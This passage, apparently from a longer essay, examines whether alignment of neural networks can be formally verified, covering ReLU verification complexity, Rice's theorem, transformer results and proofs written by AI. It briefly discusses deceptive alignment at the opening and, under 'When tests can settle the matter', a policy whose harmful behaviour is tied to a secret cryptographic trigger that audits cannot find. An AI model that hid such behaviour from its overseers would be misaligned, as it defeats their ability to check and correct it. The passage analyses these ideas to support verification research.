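The sixth is deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter reply that a deceptive agent inside the network would need to believe that the world continues after the next training update, a belief that its task of predicting people does not require. They also doubt that the agent could survive training. Some part of the network has to compute what a person would do, and the agent would only approve the result every time. A fixed "yes" would do this equally well, so gradient descent should gradually repurpose the agent's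 parameters for something more useful.

They acknowledge that the second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. It is harder to apply if the same parameters both imitate people and decide whether to imitate them. They do not extend their conclusion to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider much more dangerous.

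## Checking a trained network against a fixed specification

The guarantees for imitators concern a method of learning. A developer could instead try to prove something about a network that has already been trained. Its parameters no longer change, so it is a fixed function, and whether that function meets a given specification is a mathematical question with a definite answer. If the specification expressed the base objective, proving that the network meets it would establish inner alignment for that one network without any theory of training.

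### A proof about two units

Many neural networks use a simple unit called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with one input *x* and two such units:

> *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

The specification is that *y* ≤ 1 for every *x* between 0 and 2. There are infinitely many such inputs, so nobody can try them all.

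A quick method is to work out the range of values that each part of the network can take. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference *y* is at most 2 − 0 = 2. These *interval bounds* are correct but too weak. For *y* to equal 2, the same input would have to make ReLU(*x*) equal 2 and ReLU(*x* − 1) equal 0, which is impossible because the first requires *x* = 2 and the second requires *x* ≤ 1.

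Splitting the range at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on, solves the problem:

| Range of *x* | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(*x* − 1) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | *x* | 0 | *x*, which is at most 1 |
| 1 to 2 | *x* | *x* − 1 | *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 |

Within each range the network is an ordinary linear formula, and the two ranges cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Suppose a larger network has *n* inputs between 0 and 2, passes each through its own copy of this pair of units, and adds up the results. The specification is that the total is at most *n*. Interval bounds prove only that it is at most 2*n*. Splitting every input's range at 1 produces 2ⁿ cases, or about 1,000 for 10 inputs, a billion for 30, and 10⁹⁰ for 300.

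For this network, a shorter proof shows separately that each pair's output is at most 1, which takes 2*n* cases, and then adds the bounds. In a trained network, later layers mix the outputs of earlier ones, so there may be no such convenient way to divide the proof.

### Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete

Großmann cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. More exactly, the NP-complete problem is to decide whether some permitted input makes the network violate the specification. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that this holds for specifications made of linear inequalities, even when the inputs are bounded.

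A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, which here means running the network on an input that may violate the specification. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

ReLU networks are this hard to verify because they can compute logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*a* and *b*" is ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and "not *a*" is 1 − *a*. A network can therefore represent any logical formula, and asking whether its output can reach 1 amounts to asking whether the formula can be true. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs strictly between 0 and 1.)

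The theorem means that, if P ≠ NP, no method is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. Agarwal partly supports the claim of hardness by counting a network's linear pieces, but a large number of pieces doesn't by itself make verification hard. For example, the network with *n* pairs has 2ⁿ linear pieces and still has a short proof. Agarwal also says that deciding any non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard for networks of this kind. This is too broad, because "the output for a blank input is positive" is a non-trivial property that we can check by running the network once.

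### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm, however slow, can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof is much like Nayebi's for corrigibility. Suppose a program that never answers doesn't count as aligned. For any program *P*, we can write a new program that runs *P* and, if *P* stops, then behaves exactly like some system known to be aligned. The new program is aligned exactly when *P* stops, so a perfect checker for alignment could tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. If never answering does count as aligned, the same argument works with a misaligned system in place of the aligned one.

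Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to inner alignment. They assume a solution to outer alignment in the form of a judge, a program that returns "true" if an output is acceptable for a given input and "false" otherwise. They conclude that even with this judge, there is no general test for inner alignment, because no algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether its outputs always satisfy the judge.

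However, the theorem only applies to a class of systems that includes every possible program. An ordinary network finishes after a fixed number of operations, so, as Melo and colleagues point out, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs of *L* bits and apply the judge to each output. Agarwal likewise acknowledges that deployed language models, which have limited context windows and finite precision, fall outside the theorem. For these models, the question is decidable, but checking every input takes far too long. Even a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of plain text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible values.

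Agents are harder to check because they run their models in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They recommend keeping the number of possibilities to something like 2⁸⁰ instead of 2 to the power of a million. Even 2⁸⁰ checks would take about 38 million years at a billion checks a second, so the limit would have to be much lower or the checks would need a great many computers.

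They also argue that once a system is guaranteed to stop, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. For example, a program could take any even number greater than 2, search for two primes that add up to it, and return "safe" if it finds them and "unsafe" if it doesn't. The program always stops because there are only finitely many pairs to try. But the claim that it never returns "unsafe" is Goldbach's conjecture, which has been an open problem since 1742.

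### Transformers and very long inputs

Today's language models are transformers. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified kind that reads a string of symbols and either accepts or rejects it. At each position, an ordinary transformer takes a weighted average of information from many other positions. The simplified kind uses *unique hard attention*, which copies information from the single position with the highest score.

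They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the input. If accepting a string represents doing something forbidden, then whether the transformer accepts any string is a basic safety question.

The proof depends on the fact that a small transformer can require an enormous input. One of their examples is a string that lists the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a letter and a separator:

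> 0000a#0001b#0010c# … 1111b#

The transformer can check that each number is one more than the last and that neighbouring letters obey a given rule. With four binary digits, the string has 16 blocks of six symbols, and every extra digit doubles the number of blocks. With *N* digits, the letters can represent the memory of a computer with 2ᴺ cells, and a longer string can record that computer's whole calculation, which can take around 2 to the power of 2ᴺ steps. The shortest string the transformer accepts can therefore be about that long, or roughly 10¹⁵⁴ symbols for *N* = 9. A tester who tried only shorter strings would see the transformer reject them all.

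Unlike the result for ReLU networks, this one rules out a fast general method without assuming that P ≠ NP. It also holds for the fixed-precision arithmetic that real computers use. But it requires inputs of unlimited length, while a deployed model has a limited context window. The hard cases are transformers constructed for the proof, and the theorem doesn't show that training would produce anything like them.

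### Does this make alignment unverifiable?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues for a much stronger conclusion, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. It supports this with five groups of theorems, many of them only sketched. A Lean check of the core theorems was still in progress when the paper appeared.

The theorem about verification is correct in its basic form. If a policy acts safely exactly when a logical formula with *m* yes-or-no variables is true, then it is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula meets this condition is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for claims that no violation exists.

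Yao extends the theorem to systems that may make a few errors, but only if the permitted error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, the rate that a single bad input produces. A practical requirement such as one error in a billion meets this condition only if *m* is at most 29, and a computer can usually try all 2²⁹ inputs, about 540 million. For larger *m*, the theorem doesn't cover this error rate, contrary to Yao's claim that it falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. As with the aviation standard, about three billion random tests without an error would then be enough for 95% confidence, although they could miss a rare input on which the system deliberately misbehaves.

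Another of Yao's theorems states that the parameter settings that make a ReLU network robustly safe have *measure zero*, meaning that a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe. This is false for the network *y* = ReLU(*wx*), with *x* between 0 and 1 and the specification *y* ≤ 1. Every parameter *w* up to 1 meets the specification, and every *w* up to 0.9 meets it by a margin of at least 0.1. The proof relies on the fact that changing the parameters can reduce the safety margin, but a small change need not eliminate it. In Yao's experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the chosen safety threshold.

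Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable, misaligned system would seek out the rare situations in which safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers the worst input, but the complexity results are about the system that is hardest to verify. The proof that *y* ≤ 1 in the two-unit network covers every permitted input but needs only two cases.

Agarwal presents the limits as a trilemma. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if it always finishes in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that no verifier can be all three, but that any two are possible:

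| Verifier | Sound | Complete | Tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the network into all its linear pieces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses interval bounds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approves every system | No | Yes | Yes |

For ReLU networks and linear specifications, this follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP. Agarwal gives another argument that is supposed to hold even if P = NP. Suppose a system receives a number *x* between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if *x* is greater than a fixed threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they give the same output except when *x* is between those two thresholds. A verifier that tests only inputs outside that range can't tell them apart.

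That is true of a verifier that only runs tests, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system, so it could read θ and compare it with 0.05. Even a tester who knows the specification could choose *x* = 0.05, since an output of 1 there means that θ is below 0.05.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* accepts that an exhaustive search can in principle verify one fixed, finite system. It objects that a general AI system needs a guarantee for every finite hardware configuration. For support, it cites Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure (a finite set of objects and the relations between them). This theorem, too, is about all such statements at once, and particular ones often have ordinary proofs. For example, the proof that insertion sort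 is correct covers lists of every length.

The paper also considers AI systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its next version. Under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its next version both have a given safety property or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status. The paper concludes from this that lasting safety can be certified only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

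A system that never stops changing can still be proved harmless. The proof is easy for a program that alternates forever between two harmless behaviours, because each version leads only to the other. Developers could also restrict a system to changes that come with a proof of safety. They might have to reject many good changes that lack a proof, but they would not need an algorithm that judges every possible change.

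The paper also argues that using one AI system to supervise another only shifts the verification problem to the supervisor, because a supervisor able to judge a general AI system would be just as hard to verify. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be as simple as Lean's kernel.

### When tests can settle the matter

For any finite list of tests, there is a system that passes all of them and fails elsewhere. Changing an aligned policy's output on a single input that isn't on the list creates such a system. Yao gives the same argument for safety audits and sketches how someone could tie a policy's harmful behaviour to a secret cryptographic key. Finding the trigger would then be as hard as breaking the cryptography, even for someone who could inspect the policy.

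Tests can be conclusive if enough has already been proved about the system's structure. Suppose someone has proved that the two-unit network's output *y* is a straight line between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and another between *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. Three tests then prove the specification, because the outputs at *x* = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1, and a straight line never rises above the higher of its two ends.

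A developer who knows nothing about a network's structure can't generalise from tests in this way. They can only estimate how often the network fails on inputs like the ones they tried.

### Building a system together with its proof

A general verifier has to deal with whatever system it receives, but developers choose what to build. They can therefore look for systems that are easy to verify. The two-unit network has an equivalent with a single unit:

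> *y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

This gives the same output as before for every *x* between 0 and 2. Interval bounds are now enough, because ReLU(1 − *x*) is never negative and so *y* is never more than 1. With *n* copies, the same method gives the correct bound of *n* instead of 2*n*.

Two networks with identical behaviour can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Developers can include interval bounds in the training score, so that training favours networks whose bounds prove the specification. But a network trained this way may perform its task less well than one trained for performance alone.

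Melo and colleagues also recommend building in guarantees from the start. They start with components that provably satisfy the judge and combine them only by operations that preserve this property, which produces an infinite collection of systems that are aligned by construction. For example, an image classifier should report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The network might produce 1.3, but a final step that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0 guarantees the right range.

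A more general version, like the program that corrected the pump controller's commands, runs the judge on every output and replaces any that the judge rejects with a default that the judge accepts. This works for any network that always finishes running.

The filter takes extra computing time, and a system that often falls back on the default isn't very useful. The judge also has to be a program that can evaluate an output as soon as it is produced. That is feasible for "the confidence is between 0 and 1" but much harder for "this medical advice will help the patient", because whether the advice helps depends on what happens later. Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

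### What developers can verify today

In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, Leike used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to illustrate the scale of the problem. A theorem about the model has to include its 175 billion parameters, so the statement alone would take at least 175 gigabytes. GPT-3 also has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Most of them are random noise, but a proof has to cover them or give a formal rule for excluding them.

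According to Leike, the best methods in 2022 could verify local robustness for small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. Local robustness means that no change below a certain size to a given image can alter the network's answer. If the network labels an image "7", for instance, a proof might show that the label stays the same whenever each pixel changes by less than 1%. The proof doesn't cover other images or establish that the original label was right.

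Agarwal lists several tools for this kind of check, including Reluplex, Marabou and α-β-CROWN. In their exact modes, they take exponential time in the worst case but are practical for moderate-sized components, such as embedded controllers and classifiers with a limited range of inputs. Leike noted good progress on larger networks but thought the field was still very far from practical methods for the largest ones.

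Agarwal also ran a small experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. Training was supposed to make its output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. Interval bounds proved this for smaller regions covering up to 49% of the square. For the whole square, they guaranteed only that the output was at least 0.0002.

This result mainly shows that interval bounds are imprecise, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the specification may not hold across the whole square, in which case no sound method could prove it. The network is also small enough to check exactly. Each of its 32 units switches on along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and a computer could check all the corners almost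 instantly.

Other researchers prove theorems about the software around a language model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) provides 22 types of certificate checked in Lean. One concerns how much a text's numerical representation changes when the text is edited. Its theorem is always true, but it gives a guarantee only when a particular inequality holds. In a study with HotpotQA, a set of questions and source texts, the inequality held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short adversarial queries, so most of those queries had no guarantee.

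### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Leike suggests that verifying a large network may resemble interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs. Researchers would first work out what every neuron does, then use this knowledge to write a much shorter proof.

The network with *n* pairs is an example of how this could work. A proof that ignores the network's structure may have to consider 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 pairs. Someone who notices that each pair computes "*x*, but never more than 1" can instead prove this once, in two cases, and apply the result to every identical pair.

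In a trained network, the pairs will probably differ slightly. Suppose researchers have proved only that each pair's output stays within 0.01 of the ideal pattern. The short proof then gives a limit of 303 for 300 pairs. The true maximum may be very close to 300, because some pairs peak slightly above 1 and others slightly below. To prove a limit closer to 300, researchers would have to examine the pairs individually, which makes the proof longer.

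Small errors are a bigger problem in a network with many layers. If each layer could double the error from the layer before, the bound on an initial error of 0.01 would grow to about 10¹³ after 50 layers, which is too large to be useful. The real error might stay small, but proving that would require knowing why the errors don't build up. An explanation of a network can therefore be nearly right, and useful to researchers, without being accurate enough for a proof.

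### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now do much of the work of writing formal proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. Many came with proofs that Lean can check.

Proofs that take little human effort to produce are especially useful for long, tedious arguments that people would rarely have the patience to write. They make it more practical to verify the filters and other software around a network, and a proof about the network itself can have thousands of cases without taking up a researcher's time.

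AI systems don't remove the limits on verifying networks. If a ReLU network violates its specification, an input that causes the violation is short evidence of it. If the network meets the specification, there may be no short proof that it does. Unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, the shortest proofs for some networks grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. An AI system can't write a short proof where none exists, but it could help developers find a different network that does the same job and has a short proof, as the single-unit version of *y* does.

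Someone must also choose the statement to prove. When a model generates a Lean proof meant to settle a known conjecture, mathematicians can compare the Lean theorem with the conjecture, whose meaning they already agree on. There is no agreed statement of alignment to compare against, so a valid proof could establish as little as the proof for the empty-list program.

The statement includes a description of the network as well as the specification, and Agarwal stresses that the verified network has to represent the deployed one. Rounding alone can make the deployed network violate a specification that the verified one meets. In exact arithmetic, *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1) equals 1 for every *x* above 1, so the specification *y* ≤ 1 holds however large *x* is. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, an input of 9,007,199,254,740,994 gives *y* = 2, because the computer can't represent *x* − 1 exactly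 and rounds it down. Lean would accept a proof that the exact formula meets the specification, but the program would still violate it.
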